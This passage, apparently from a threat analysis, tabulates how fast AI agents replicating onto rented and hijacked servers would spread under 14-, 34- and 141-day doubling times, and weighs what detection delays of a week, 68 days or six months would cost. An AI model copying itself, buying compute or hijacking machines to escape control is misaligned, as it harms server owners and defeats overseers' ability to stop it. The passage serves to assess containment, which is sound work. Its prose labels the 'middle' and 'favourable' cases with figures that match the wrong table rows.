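The table uses the week that Hugging Face took, the 68 days that OpenAI took, and six months.

| Doubling time | 7 days | 68 days | 180 days |
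|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 times | 29 times | 7,400 times |
| 34 days | 1.2 times | 4 times | 39 times |
| 141 days | 1.03 times | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |

In the middle case, ten servers would become 14 during a delay as long as OpenAI's 68 days, so investigators would lose little by taking that time to be sure of what they had found. In the favourable case, ten servers would become 40 over the same period and about 390 after six months. Stopping them at that point would take an international investigation, rather than the few calls to hosting companies that would have been enough at 68 days.

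The 14-day row shows why people worry about delay, but no evidence so far supports a doubling time that short on rented servers. At that rate, ten servers would become 290 in 68 days. A 7,400-fold increase would require 74,000 servers, far more than the agents could pay for.

The number of hijacked servers could double faster, about every nine days. But if 200 machines were suitable, ten hijacked servers would become about 90 in eight weeks and then level off near 100. A long delay in detection would therefore do less harm than the doubling time suggests, unless the agents used the time to find suitable machines beyond those 200.
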